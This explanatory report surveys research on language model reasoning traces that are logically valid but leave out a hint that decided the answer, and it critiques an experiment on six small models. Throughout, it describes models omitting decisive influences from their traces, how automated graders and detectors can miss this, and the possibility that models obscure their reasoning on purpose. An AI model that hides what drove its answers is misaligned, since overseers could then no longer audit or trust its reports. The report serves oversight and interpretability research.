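# Correct-but-incomplete explanations: how a logically valid reasoning trace can omit the evidence that determined an answer

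## What a correct-but-incomplete explanation is

A correct-but-incomplete explanation is a language model's step-by-step explanation in which the steps are valid but some information that determined the answer is missing. The name comes from Richards, Sanz-Cruzado Puig and Mccreadie's *Correct but Incomplete* (2026), a paper from the University of Glasgow. Such explanations are a problem for anyone who reads a model's reasoning to find out how it reached its answer, because checking the steps for mistakes won't reveal the omission.

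The explanations in this report are chains of thought, also called reasoning traces, which are the step-by-step text a model writes before its final answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates them with a problem about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. When the example in the prompt gave only a question and answer, the model answered 27. When the example included a worked solution, the model wrote out 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), describes this prompting method as standard. Since 2024, developers have also trained reasoning models to write long traces without any examples in the prompt.

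The steps help because a model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the computation for each token passes through a fixed number of layers. A long enough series of dependent steps does not fit into one pass, so the model has to write intermediate results down and read them back. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that the trace then serves as working memory. On easier tasks, models often write out steps they don't need. Either way, the trace may not list everything the answer depended on. Wei and colleagues called the chain of thought "an interpretable window" into the model's behavior, but added that fully characterizing the computations behind an answer remained an open question.

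People who have to justify decisions would like to use a model's written reasoning to see how it reached its answer. Richards and colleagues compare this to an examiner who reads a few worked problems and infers how competent the candidate is in general, which makes sense only if the candidate really used the steps on the page to get the answers. In medicine, a model that estimates the likelihood of lung cancer from a CT scan can add a written rationale for the doctor to compare with clinical guidelines. In law, researchers have prompted models to work through a legal syllogism (a rule, the facts, a conclusion) before predicting a judgment. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes both uses and estimates that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought also present it as a way to interpret the model.

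Regulators also want explanations. US law exempts some clinical software from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations. In its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) mentions identifying the inputs behind a recommendation as one thing that makes such review possible. US lenders who refuse an application must disclose their principal reasons, and in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) requires that these "accurately describe the factors actually considered". Financial supervisors generally expect firms to be able to explain the AI models they use for critical activities, according to *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper by Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues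 (2025).

A chain of thought is easy to obtain, since the model supplies it along with the answer, but it may not meet such demands. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that an appealing explanation need not represent the model's internal reasoning. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish the raw traces of their reasoning models, so outsiders often cannot read them.

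### A worked example

Suppose a model gets this problem. A library has 5 shelves with 12 books on each. Readers borrow 25 books and later return 7. How many books are on the shelves? The model writes 5 × 12 = 60, 60 − 25 = 35 and 35 − 7 = 28, and it answers 28. It subtracted the returned books instead of adding them.

Now a user gives the model the same problem but adds "I think the answer is 42" at the end. This time the model writes that 5 shelves of 12 hold 60 books, that 25 loans leave 35, and that 7 returns bring the total to 42. It correctly answers 42. Every step is valid, but the trace never mentions the user's guess.

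The extra sentence is a hint, which is text in a prompt that points to a particular answer. Other examples are a leaked answer key or a mark beside one of the options. The change from 28 to 42 is a flip, which means the model's answer changes when the hint is added. If the model always gives the same output for the same prompt, the hint must have caused the flip, because nothing else changed. But many systems choose their words partly at random, so a single flip could be due to chance.

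The flip does not show how the hint worked. The number 42 may have changed the last step from subtraction to addition, and the sum then produced the answer. Or the guess may have fixed the answer from the start, and the model then wrote steps to fit it, which researchers call post-hoc rationalization. The model could write the same steps in both cases.

A model discloses a hint when it states in its trace that the hint played a part in the answer. Papers often call this "verbalizing" or "acknowledging" the hint, and they differ on what counts. Suppose the model had begun its trace by mentioning the user's suggestion of 42 and proposing to check it, then done the same sums. Richards and colleagues count an explicit check against the guess as acknowledgment. *Lie to Me* (2026), which uses language models to grade traces, instructs them to count a hint only if it was a reason for the answer,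 and a mention followed by independent verification does not qualify. The trace would count as disclosure under only one of these standards, so disclosure rates from different papers are not directly comparable.

### What a reader can notice

Traces differ in whether their steps are valid and in whether they disclose the information that decided the answer. Richards and colleagues count a trace as logically valid if its steps are internally consistent and sufficient to derive the stated answer. They judge this separately from what actually produced the answer. Combining validity and disclosure gives four cases, each illustrated here with a version of the library problem.

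| | Decisive information disclosed | Decisive information omitted |
|---|---|---|
| Steps valid | Full explanation: the trace gives the guess of 42 as the reason for rethinking the last step, then derives 42 | Correct-but-incomplete explanation: the trace derives 42 and leaves out the guess |
| Steps invalid | Honest error: with no guess in the prompt, the trace subtracts the 7 returned books and ends at 28 | Incoherent trace: the steps are out of order or unconnected, yet end at 42. Wrong trace: the steps are in order but one is false, such as 35 − 7 = 42 |

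The honest error, honest only in the sense that nothing decisive is missing, is the easiest to deal with. If the written steps really produced the answer, a reader can find the faulty subtraction, correct it and know why the answer came out as 28.

In an incoherent trace, the reader notices that the steps do not follow from one another. *Contrastive Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2023) defines coherence as correct order, meaning that a later step cannot be a precondition of an earlier one, and puts logical mistakes in a separate category. The reader finds a logical mistake in the wrong trace, where the steps lead to 28 but the answer is 42. This mismatch suggests that 42 probably came from an influence the trace leaves out.

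*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) builds an automated check on much the same idea. A language model grader receives the problem, the hint and the response, and looks for flawed reasoning that happens to reach the hinted answer. It counts reasons that better support a different option, or that only restate the hinted one, as signs of steering. If the reasoning is enough to derive the answer on its own, the grader must conclude that the hint did not steer the response. A correct-but-incomplete trace would therefore pass, even though the grader sees the hint.

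Readers can discount an answer if the explanation mentions the guess that influenced it. When the explanation is correct but incomplete, they can check every line and find no error without learning about the guess. Readers who also have the prompt can see the guess and that it matches the answer, but they can't tell whether the model relied on it, because a model that could solve the problem unaided might write exactly the same lines. They need the run without the guess to distinguish the two cases.

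In arithmetic this can happen only when the hint is right, because no sound steps lead from the library's figures to a wrong total. On questions of judgment, where a competent writer could argue reasonably for more than one diagnosis or verdict, the trace may have no faulty steps even when the hint is wrong.

### Two senses of "incomplete"

A trace can be incomplete because it lacks a reasoning step. If the model had written only that the shelves hold 60 books and that the answer is therefore 42, a reader would not know what happened to the other 18. When Wei and colleagues reviewed wrong answers by hand, they listed "one reasoning step missing" among the minor mistakes. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) uses a prompt that tells the model not to skip any necessary logical step. A reader can find this kind of gap by following the argument, and can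 often fill it in.

A trace can also omit something that influenced the answer, which is the kind of incompleteness Richards and colleagues mean. This omission leaves no gap in the argument. The sums in the library derivation are equally sound whether or not it mentions the user's guess.

The US credit rule requires a lender to disclose every factor that was a principal reason for refusing an applicant. The lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and may simply write "length of residence". Unlike the resulting notice, which lists the main influences with almost no reasoning, a correct-but-incomplete trace gives all the reasoning but leaves out a main influence.

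No readable text could record everything that affects a model's output, so there must be some limit on what a trace has to contain. Barez and colleagues require an explanation to disclose all the relevant causal aspects, but do not expect it to match the internal computation one to one. Richards and colleagues limit the requirement to decisive evidence. In practice, the guess counts as decisive because the answer goes back to 28 when the guess is removed.

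### Faithful and plausible explanations

Before this kind of explanation had a name, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect the process that produced the model's output. In their example, a judge receives a model's prediction about whether someone will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that situation. They also argued that people cannot assess faithfulness by reading an explanation, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation.

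*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that plausibility does not depend on whether the model is correct. A correct argument can also be unfaithful. In a definition quoted in *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), Camburu warns against confusing faithfulness with good argumentation for the task, which is unrelated to how a particular model decides. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found models justifying their answers without mentioning biases in the prompt that had influenced those answers. The 2026 paper then named the case where such a justification is also sound.

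Researchers disagree on whether to call that case unfaithful. Barez and colleagues define a faithful chain of thought as sound, causally relevant and complete, so a trace that omits a decisive hint is unfaithful because it is incomplete. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that this confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A model's computation is spread across a large network, so describing it in sentences means compressing it and leaving things out. If the guess tipped the library model from subtracting to adding, and the model then did add, its trace describes the addition accurately but doesn't help an auditor who needed to know about the guess. Jacovi and Goldberg had already proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, which leaves room for Zaman and Srivastava's view.

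### Omission and lying

The definition does not address intent. A lie is ordinarily a false statement meant to deceive, and the library trace contains no false statement. If the model had written that it worked without the user's guess, that statement would have been false, which is a different fault. Richards and colleagues classify traces by what the text contains, which is poor evidence of whether the model meant to deceive.

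A trace can omit evidence without any intent to hide it. One cause is the compression that Zaman and Srivastava describe. Another may be convention, since models learn from textbooks, whose worked solutions seldom record what first suggested the answer to the author. Training could also discourage a model from mentioning some influences. Korbak and colleagues point out that when a model without special reasoning training writes a trace, the text is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as the rest of its output. They also think future models might obscure their reasoning deliberately. The library trace is consistent with any of these causes.

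## Theory: why a valid argument need not show what decided the answer

Checking the sums in the library problem shows that 42 follows from the figures given, regardless of who wrote the sums or why. The same model answered 28 when nobody had suggested 42, and checking the sums does not explain why its answer changed.

### Validity and causation

Validity is a relation between premises and a conclusion, and it does not depend on who does the reasoning. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap explains in *On Inductive Logic* that premises entail a conclusion if the conclusion is true in every possible case in which the premises are true. For example, in every case where a library has 12 books on each of 5 shelves, lends 25 and gets 7 back, the shelves end up holding 42.

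What determined an answer is a causal question about the system that gave it. To answer it, we have to change something, such as the guess or a line of the trace, and see whether the answer changes too. Barez and colleagues suggest testing a single step by replacing a statement in the trace with its negation. If the answer stays the same, the statement was irrelevant to it. A line can be true and essential to the argument but still be irrelevant by this test, because the model may never have used it.

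Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, measure both kinds of dependence in the same trace. For each step, they find a smallest set of earlier steps that, together with the problem, imply it. They then estimate how much the model's prediction of that step also depends on earlier steps outside the set, and count this extra dependence as unfaithful. On mathematical and multi-hop questions, the extra dependence had only a weak or inconsistent association with whether the answer was correct, so a correct answer is poor evidence that the model relied on the steps that support it. The measure takes the whole prompt as given, so it would not detect the influence of a user's guess placed there.

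### The superstitious lawyer

Philosophers have long discussed the same gap in people, who can have good reasons for a belief without holding it for those reasons. They use the term "basing relation" for the link between a belief and the reasons for which someone holds it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* recounts the standard puzzle about this link, which comes from a 1971 paper by Keith Lehrer.

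A lawyer's client is accused of eight murders. The evidence shows that he committed seven, and everyone assumes he committed the eighth. The lawyer has absolute faith in fortune-telling cards, and a reading convinces him that the client is innocent of the eighth. He goes back over the evidence and finds a complicated argument that proves it. He can see that the argument works, but like everyone else he badly wants to believe that a single killer has been caught, and only his faith in the cards can overcome that wish.

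If the lawyer presents his argument in court, the jurors can check each step and rightly acquit the client of that murder. They will not learn about the cards, so his speech is a correct-but-incomplete explanation of his belief.

Lehrer thought the argument gives the lawyer knowledge even though it does not cause his belief. Alvin Goldman disagreed, denying that a man knows something he believes solely because of the cards. Bondy and Carter report in *The Superstitious Lawyer's Inference* that the case has divided epistemologists ever since. An auditor of a language model does not need to settle this dispute, which is about whether the lawyer is justified. The auditor wants to know about causes, and the story stipulates what caused the lawyer's belief.

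How to read a trace depends partly on which theory of basing is used. *Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy, 2017) outlines a dispositional theory, on which a belief rests on a reason if the person would tend to revise or drop the belief on losing the reason. Removing a hint and asking the model again is nearly the same test. On another theory, a belief rests on the reasons the person would give in its defense. By that standard, the answer of 42 rests on the sums because the model cites them, but this does not help predict what the model will do without the guess.

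Causal theories require the reason to cause the belief in an appropriate way. This qualification excludes cases like one from Alvin Plantinga, in which a man suddenly sees Sylvia, gets rattled, spills tea on his leg and comes to believe that his leg hurts. Seeing Sylvia helped cause the belief but is not his reason for it. A user's guess could affect a model in a similar way. Suppose the guess of 42 only prompted the model to write more carefully, and it then correctly counted returned books as back on the shelf. The answer would flip from 28 to 42, but the model would not have used the suggested number as a reason. A flip therefore shows that the guess made a difference, but not that the model relied on what the user suggested.

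*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) applies the basing relation to language models. It compares them to a student who gives the right answer while ignoring the teacher's sound explanation, and argues that their outputs systematically lack proper basing. "Systematically" is probably too strong, because Zaman and Srivastava found that even traces that leave out a hint can affect the answer.

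### When an omission undermines the answer

Adding a premise to a valid deduction cannot make it invalid, so nothing the trace left out can affect its validity. If the library's figures entail 42, they still entail it once the reader learns about the user's guess. But an omitted fact can show that a premise is false. If the prompt also said that one shelf was empty, the model should not have started from 5 × 12, and the answer would be wrong even though the steps were valid.

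Inductive arguments are different because their evidence supports a conclusion only to some degree, and further evidence can change that degree. Suppes (1966), in *Probabilistic Inference and the Concept of Total Evidence*, describes a man named Jones, who is more likely to live at least fifteen more years given that he is between 50 and 60 than given that he is between 55 and 65. Both descriptions fit Jones, so two reasonable-looking arguments reach different figures. Each omits that he is known to be between 55 and 60.

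Carnap's answer was the requirement of total evidence, which is to judge a hypothesis on all the relevant evidence available. He assigned it to the methodology of induction, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*. Suppes observed that the requirement is "totally missing in deductive logic" and took this absence as a reason to distrust the requirement. People forecast the weather and catch balls without listing their evidence. Suppes also argued that the two figures for Jones do not conflict, since each belongs to a probability measure conditioned on different information. This removes the contradiction, but someone selling Jones life insurance still has to choose a figure.

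Schurz (2024), in *The Principle of Total Evidence*, shows how ignoring evidence can lead to a worse decision. In a sunny region the chance of rain tomorrow is 20%, but a falling barometer raises it to 95%. Carrying an umbrella is worth 3 if it rains and −1 if it stays dry, and leaving it at home is worth 0. Based on the climate alone, carrying it has an expected value of 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2, so leaving it at home is better. With the barometer reading, the expected value of carrying it rises to 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 1 = 2.8. Schurz reconstructs a 1967 proof by I. J. Good that considering free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision. A trace that cited only the climate and concluded that the umbrella should be left at home would contain no error, but following it would be a bad decision if the barometer had fallen.

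The harm therefore depends on the kind of argument and on what is missing. Suppose a model recommends sending a patient home and cites a normal temperature and a steady pulse. If the prompt also contained a worrying blood test result, the cited findings support the recommendation but the full record may not. If a referring doctor's remark that it was "probably nothing" decided the answer, the model may have picked out the findings that fit the remark, and two normal readings are less reassuring when they were selected from ten. In both cases the reader should trust the recommendation less. If the missing item was instead a normal scan, the recommendation has better support than the trace suggests.

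In the library problem, someone who has checked the figures and the steps can rely on 42, whatever led the model to it. The omission matters only when the reader decides whether to trust the model's next answer. The reader might conclude from the clean derivation that the model can solve such problems, but without the guess it subtracts the returned books. Likewise, the lawyer's client deserves acquittal on the eighth charge, but the next client has reason to worry about what the cards will show. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) makes the related point that when a trace does match the computation but nothing secures the match, it lasts only until the model has an incentive to break it.

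### Three routes to the answer

A small graph helps distinguish the ways a model that is given the guess might arrive at 42. Each arrow means that one thing can affect another.

```
prompt (with the guess) ───> trace ───> answer
           │                              ▲
           └──────────────────────────────┘
```

The guess can affect the answer directly, without going through the trace, as the lower arrow shows. In that case the model takes 42 from the prompt whatever the sums are, and would still answer 42 if someone changed the 35 in the trace to 30. The lawyer's belief is similar, since he would keep it even if his argument turned out to be flawed.

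The guess can also influence the trace (upper arrows). It changes the last subtraction to an addition, and the model then takes its answer from the sum.

The model might instead have reached 42 without the guess, because it would have added the returned books either way. In that case, leaving the guess out of the trace does no harm.

Zaman and Srivastava raise the possibility that a model uses several lines of reasoning at once, only one of which involves the hint, while the trace reports another. Philosophers call an outcome overdetermined when more than one cause would have been enough to produce it. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is a table with four legs at the corners and a fifth in the middle, where either the four or the one would hold it up. The table stays up without the middle leg, even if that leg was bearing weight. Similarly, removing a hint can leave the answer unchanged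 and so fail to reveal that the model used it. A trace that omitted such a hint would not count as correct-but-incomplete under the definition by Richards and colleagues, which covers only decisive evidence. Many causal theorists would still say that both the hint and the reported reasoning were causes of the answer.

Randomness makes the routes even harder to tell apart. Suppose a model answers 42 in 30 of 100 runs without the guess and in 90 of 100 with it. If the guess never stops a run from answering 42, about 60 of those 90 answers needed it, but a single run with the guess doesn't show whether its answer was one of the 60. Experimenters can estimate how much of a hint's influence goes around the trace (its direct effect) and how much goes through it (its indirect effect), but these estimates are averages over many questions.

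### Sufficiency, completeness and necessity

In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) use the same graph to define three properties that a faithful trace should have. P stands for the prompt, C for the chain of thought and A for the answer.

- A trace is sufficient if H(A | C) is low. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so a low value means that someone who has read the trace can predict the answer.
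- A trace is complete if I(P; A | C) is close to zero. I is mutual information, and a value near zero means that the prompt adds almost nothing to what the trace already reveals about the answer.
- A trace is necessary if the answer depends causally on it, so that changing the trace changes the answer. Testing this takes an intervention, because a transcript alone cannot show it.

Four versions of the library problem show how an explanation can have some of these properties and lack others. Completeness depends on what happens across different prompts, so each version assumes that the user's guess and the number of returned books can vary.

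| What the model does | Sufficient | Complete | Necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes sums that reach 42, then repeats whatever number the user guessed | Yes | No | No |
| Writes "Let me think" and picks a number at random | No | Yes | No |
| Writes "60 − 25 = 35, then add the returns" and takes the 7 from the prompt | No | No | Yes |
| Writes 35 + 7 = 42 because of the guess, then takes its answer from the sum | Yes | Yes | Yes |

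The random number counts as complete only trivially, since nothing in the prompt affects it. The row about repeating the guess depends on who predicts the answer. Jia and colleagues measure sufficiency with a separate model that stands in for an outside reader. After seeing the sums, that reader would expect 42, even if the user had guessed 50 and the model was about to answer 50. The paper describes the three properties as logically independent, but this is not quite true of the formulas alone. If the trace left no uncertainty about the model's own answer, the prompt could add nothing, so the trace would be complete.

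In the last row, which matters most here, the trace has all three properties but never mentions the guess. Completeness under the formula requires that nothing affect the answer by bypassing the trace, whereas Richards and colleagues call a trace incomplete when it fails to disclose decisive evidence. When the guess affects the answer by shaping the steps, a trace can be complete under the formula and still be correct but incomplete in their sense.

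Jia and colleagues checked their measures on science questions where a hint had changed the answer. As judged by four language models, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. The sufficiency scores also ranked Qwen3-8B higher, but one measure of necessity, which blocks the model's access to its trace and records how far the answer shifts, ranked it lower. Jia and colleagues attribute this reversal to a bias in the necessity measure. It may also reflect a real difference, since a model can mention a hint in its trace but hardly use the trace to reach its answer.

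### Why reading the trace may not settle the matter

A model that relied on the guess may write the same lines as one that did not. *SIFT* (2026) states the resulting limit on detectors as a theorem. A detector's score depends only on what it observes, so two mechanisms that produce identical observations under every available test get identical scores. A different kind of test might distinguish them, but a more capable detector or more data from the same tests would not.

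In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) treat faithfulness as a relation between a trace and a computation, so nobody can establish it from the trace alone. They also point out that summarizing or polishing a raw trace can remove information. If a summary doesn't mention the guess, a reader can't tell whether the model or the summarizer left it out.

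Asking the model may not help either. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* cites a finding by Lindsey that conversation alone cannot distinguish genuine introspection from confabulation. People could in principle have the same trouble. The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer imagined a "debasing demon" that leaves someone with true beliefs and good reasons for them, but makes the beliefs rest on bad reasons instead. The victim may be mistaken about which reasons their beliefs rest on, and would defend the beliefs with the good ones.

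Some failures are visible in the text. Barez and colleagues note that a reader can catch a model that miscalculates a triangle's side as 16 and then uses the correct 13 without mentioning the correction, because the steps contradict each other. They recommend changing the prompt and comparing answers to detect a hint's influence. They think only an examination of the model's internals will reveal a memorized shortcut when the trace is coherent.

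In practice, reliance on hidden evidence may make valid traces more or less common, so a valid trace can carry some information. An example with invented numbers shows how little that may be. Suppose 20% of a model's answers rest on evidence that the trace does not disclose. Valid traces accompany 50% of those answers and 90% of the rest. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that an answer with a valid trace rests on hidden evidence is

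(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.10 / 0.82 ≈ 12%.

Of 1,000 answers, 820 have valid traces, and 100 of those rest on hidden evidence. Checking every step and finding no fault therefore lowers the probability that an answer rests on hidden evidence from 20% to about 12%. Finding a fault changes the probability much more, raising it to about 56%, because 100 of the 180 answers with invalid traces rest on hidden evidence.

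The result depends heavily on how well the model can argue for an answer it got by other means. If only 10% of the answers resting on hidden evidence had valid traces, a valid trace would lower the probability of hidden evidence from 20% to under 3%. If 90% did, the same share as for other answers, the probability would stay at 20% and checking the steps would not help detect hidden evidence. On hard problems, a valid trace could even raise the probability, because a leaked answer may help a model find a sound derivation it would otherwise miss. If 90% of the answers resting on hidden evidence had valid traces and 50% of the others did, a valid trace would raise the probability from 20% to 31%. The library model is one such case, since it wrote valid steps only when it had the guess.

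## The experiment that measured validity and omission together

How much a reader learns from a valid trace depends on how often a model writes one for an answer it got by other means. Richards and colleagues measured something close to this frequency in a paper presented at the 2026 European Conference on Information Retrieval. They inserted the correct answer into prompts for six models and collected cases in which a wrong answer became right. Then they checked by hand whether each trace mentioned the inserted answer and whether its steps were valid.

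### Design

All six models have publicly available weights, and at 7 to 8 billion parameters they are small by current standards. Qwen 2.5, OLMo, Mistral and LLaMA 3.1 had the usual training to follow instructions. The other two, DeepSeek-Qwen and DeepSeek-LLaMA, are versions of Qwen and LLaMA that DeepSeek trained to reason like its much larger model R1.

The questions came from three standard test sets, with 150 drawn at random from each. ARC-Easy has multiple-choice science questions, GSM8K has arithmetic word problems, and *BoolQ* (Clark, Lee and colleagues, 2019) has yes-or-no questions that people had typed into Google, such as whether a hurricane has ever hit the UK.

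Each model answered the questions with two prompts. The second was the same as the first but added the correct answer, presented as a user's guess. Richards and colleagues adapted this method from Chen and colleagues, who had put similar hints into prompts for larger models. The instructions were to put the reasoning inside one pair of tags and the final answer inside another. The temperature was 0, so the models always picked the most likely next token instead of sampling one at random.

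In an example from the poster by Richards and colleagues, James has one tank with 20 fish and two more tanks with twice as many fish each. Given only the question, the model writes that the second two tanks have 40 fish, adds 20 + 40 and answers 60. When the line "Guess: 100" appears below the question, it writes 20 + 40 + 40 = 100 and never mentions the guess.

For each model, Richards and colleagues took 30 flips from a wrong answer to the right one, which gave them 180 traces. The first author sorted these into three categories:

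- The trace acknowledges the guess, for instance by starting from it.
- The trace leaves the guess out but gives a derivation that would justify the answer "if taken at face value". This is the correct-but-incomplete category.
- The trace leaves the guess out and is incoherent, irrelevant or incorrect.

The annotator first looked for any acknowledgment, and judged the steps only where there was none.

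### Results

The accuracies below are percentages, first without the guess and then with it. Richards and colleagues reported the last two columns only as percentages, but each model had 30 flips, so these convert to whole numbers of traces.

| Model | ARC-Easy | BoolQ | GSM8K | Flips that omit the guess | Valid traces among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.2 → 25.8 | 33.8 → 64.8 | 89.5 → 92.0 | 30 of 30 (100%) | 14 of 30 (46.7%) |
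| DeepSeek-LLaMA 8B | 69.5 → 80.0 | 33.5 → 58.8 | 28.8 → 51.5 | 29 of 30 (96.7%) | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
| OLMo 7B | 23.5 → 29.8 | 10.0 → 61.8 | 14.2 → 24.2 | 30 of 30 (100%) | 11 of 30 (36.7%) |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 7B | 22.0 → 29.0 | 29.5 → 60.5 | 32.8 → 47.8 | 27 of 30 (90.0%) | 15 of 27 (55.6%) |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 86.2 → 95.0 | 43.5 → 62.2 | 35.2 → 37.8 | 28 of 30 (93.3%) | 15 of 28 (53.6%) |
| Mistral 8B | 47.8 → 73.5 | 17.0 → 75.0 | 58.0 → 73.8 | 29 of 30 (96.7%) | 15 of 29 (51.7%) |

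Accuracy rose in all 18 comparisons. Richards and colleagues give the range as 2.6 to 58 points, though Qwen's gain on GSM8K is 2.5. The poster's range of 10 to 33 points matches the models' average gains over the three datasets. Richards and colleagues' abstract on the conference website has somewhat different numbers (gains of 11 to 36%, and omission from sound explanations in up to 56% of cases), perhaps from an earlier version of the analysis.

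173 of the 180 traces omit the guess, and 7 acknowledge it. Of the 173, 87 are valid and 86 are not. Someone who checked only the steps would therefore have passed about half of the traces that omit the guess.

### How precise the percentages are

DeepSeek-LLaMA's 58.6% looks much higher than OLMo's 36.7%, but each figure comes from about 30 traces. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested methods for putting error bars on small evaluations. They found that the usual normal approximation gives ranges that are too narrow, and they recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one instead. For a proportion p in a sample of n, the 95% Wilson interval is

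(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

The 95% Wilson interval is 22% to 54% for OLMo (11 valid traces out of 30) and 41% to 74% for DeepSeek-LLaMA (17 out of 29). The intervals overlap, and combining them gives a 95% interval for the difference between the models of −3 to 44 percentage points, so the data are compatible with no difference. These two models also have the lowest and highest rates of the six, which makes the gap look more meaningful than it is. If every model had a true rate of one half, samples of this size would usually vary about as much as these do.

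The omission rates are also uncertain. The Wilson interval for Qwen's 30 out of 30 runs from 89% to 100%, whereas the normal approximation would give 100% with no uncertainty. For DeepSeek-Qwen's 27 out of 30, the Wilson interval runs from 74% to 97%. Richards and colleagues decline to claim rates for particular models or datasets, citing the small sample and the artificial setup.

The intervals account only for random variation in which flips were sampled, not for annotation errors. One person made all the judgments, so the experiment did not measure how often a second annotator would have agreed.

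Richards and colleagues also do not report how many of the 180 flips came from each dataset. BoolQ accounts for about 61% of the total gain in accuracy, so a random draw would probably consist mostly of yes-or-no questions. Validity is a looser standard for these questions because a few plausible sentences can support either answer, whereas a derivation of the right number of fish has to get the arithmetic right. If one of those sentences is false, the derivation may still justify the answer at face value, and it is unclear whether the annotator would have put such a trace in the second or third category.

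### Whether the guess decided the answer

Richards and colleagues infer from each flip that the guess determined the model's answer. Because the temperature was 0, the added line must have caused the flip, but the guess in that line was not necessarily the reason.

Small changes in wording can also affect whether a model gets a question right. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) asked models questions using 12 differently worded templates and had people judge the answers. On ARC-Challenge, the harder companion to ARC-Easy, the answers to 86% of the questions they checked were either right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the figure was 68%. Adding one line could change some answers too, though presumably fewer than 12 rewordings would.

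A neutral line in the same place, such as "Guess: not sure", would have shown how many, but Richards and colleagues did not include such a control. It would be especially useful for BoolQ, which has only two possible answers, so any change to a wrong answer makes it right. The added line did have some systematic effect beyond disturbance, because random switching between "yes" and "no" would pull accuracy toward 50%, and all six models scored between 58.8% and 75.0% with the guess.

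Another weakness is that the experiment runs each question only once without the guess. A model that gets a question wrong once may still be capable of getting it right. In *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a replication from Redwood Research, re-asking without the hint produced at least one correct answer for about 41% of the questions a model had first got wrong. This check requires some randomness, because repeating the same prompt at temperature 0 would add nothing. *Lie to Me* also uses one unhinted run per question, which it compares with runs for six types of hint.

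### Scores below chance

Some of the scores without the guess are too low to be explained by ignorance. On BoolQ, OLMo scored 10% and Mistral 17%, and no model reached 50%. Random answers would score about 50%, and always giving the more common answer would score 62%, according to Clark and colleagues. A model that answered every question "yes" or "no" could score 10% only if it had information about most of the correct answers and gave the opposite. Qwen's 15.2% on ARC-Easy is also below chance, since most questions there have four options.

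More likely, many replies contained no answer that the scoring program could read. If OLMo's readable answers on BoolQ were right at least half the time, no more than 20% of its replies contained a readable answer. This is an inference from the published accuracies. Richards and colleagues do not discuss the low baselines or describe how they extracted the answers.

Scores from other papers make the inference more plausible. *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models* (Srivastava, Cao and Wang, 2025) tested 72 small models and used GPT-4 models to grade their answers on these datasets. *Retro-Search* (2025) and *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) report GSM8K scores for the two distilled models.

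| Model and dataset | Score without the guess | Score elsewhere | Source of the second score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, GSM8K | 89.5% | 91.8% | Srivastava and colleagues |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B, ARC-Easy | 86.2% | 92.1% | Srivastava and colleagues |
| Mistral, GSM8K | 58.0% | 54.8% | Srivastava and colleagues |
| Mistral, ARC-Easy | 47.8% | 89.0% | Srivastava and colleagues |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 35.2% | 83.5% | Srivastava and colleagues |
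| Qwen 2.5 7B, ARC-Easy | 15.2% | 96.0% | Srivastava and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 7B, GSM8K | 32.8% | 86.7% | *Retro-Search* |
| DeepSeek-LLaMA 8B, GSM8K | 28.8% | 71.5% | *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* |

The prompts and question samples differ between these papers, and the Mistral versions may too, so gaps of a few points mean little. But Qwen got 96% of easy science questions right under one prompt and 15% under another, and a change in scientific knowledge is unlikely to explain that gap.

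Srivastava and colleagues also show how large scoring errors can be. On 100 ARC-Easy questions, people judged 93 of LLaMA 3.1's answers correct, whereas a program that looked for fixed patterns in the text marked only 3 correct. They found that smaller models in particular struggle to keep to a strict output format. Richards and colleagues required a format with two pairs of tags, which may have caused similar trouble.

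The distilled models may have had an additional problem with temperature 0. DeepSeek recommends a temperature of 0.5 to 0.7 for the R1 series to prevent endless repetition. In *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts* (2026), always picking the most likely token made a distilled model repeat itself endlessly, and its scores differed by 12 to 18 points from those at temperature 0.6. A reply that never ends has no final answer, so it counts as wrong.

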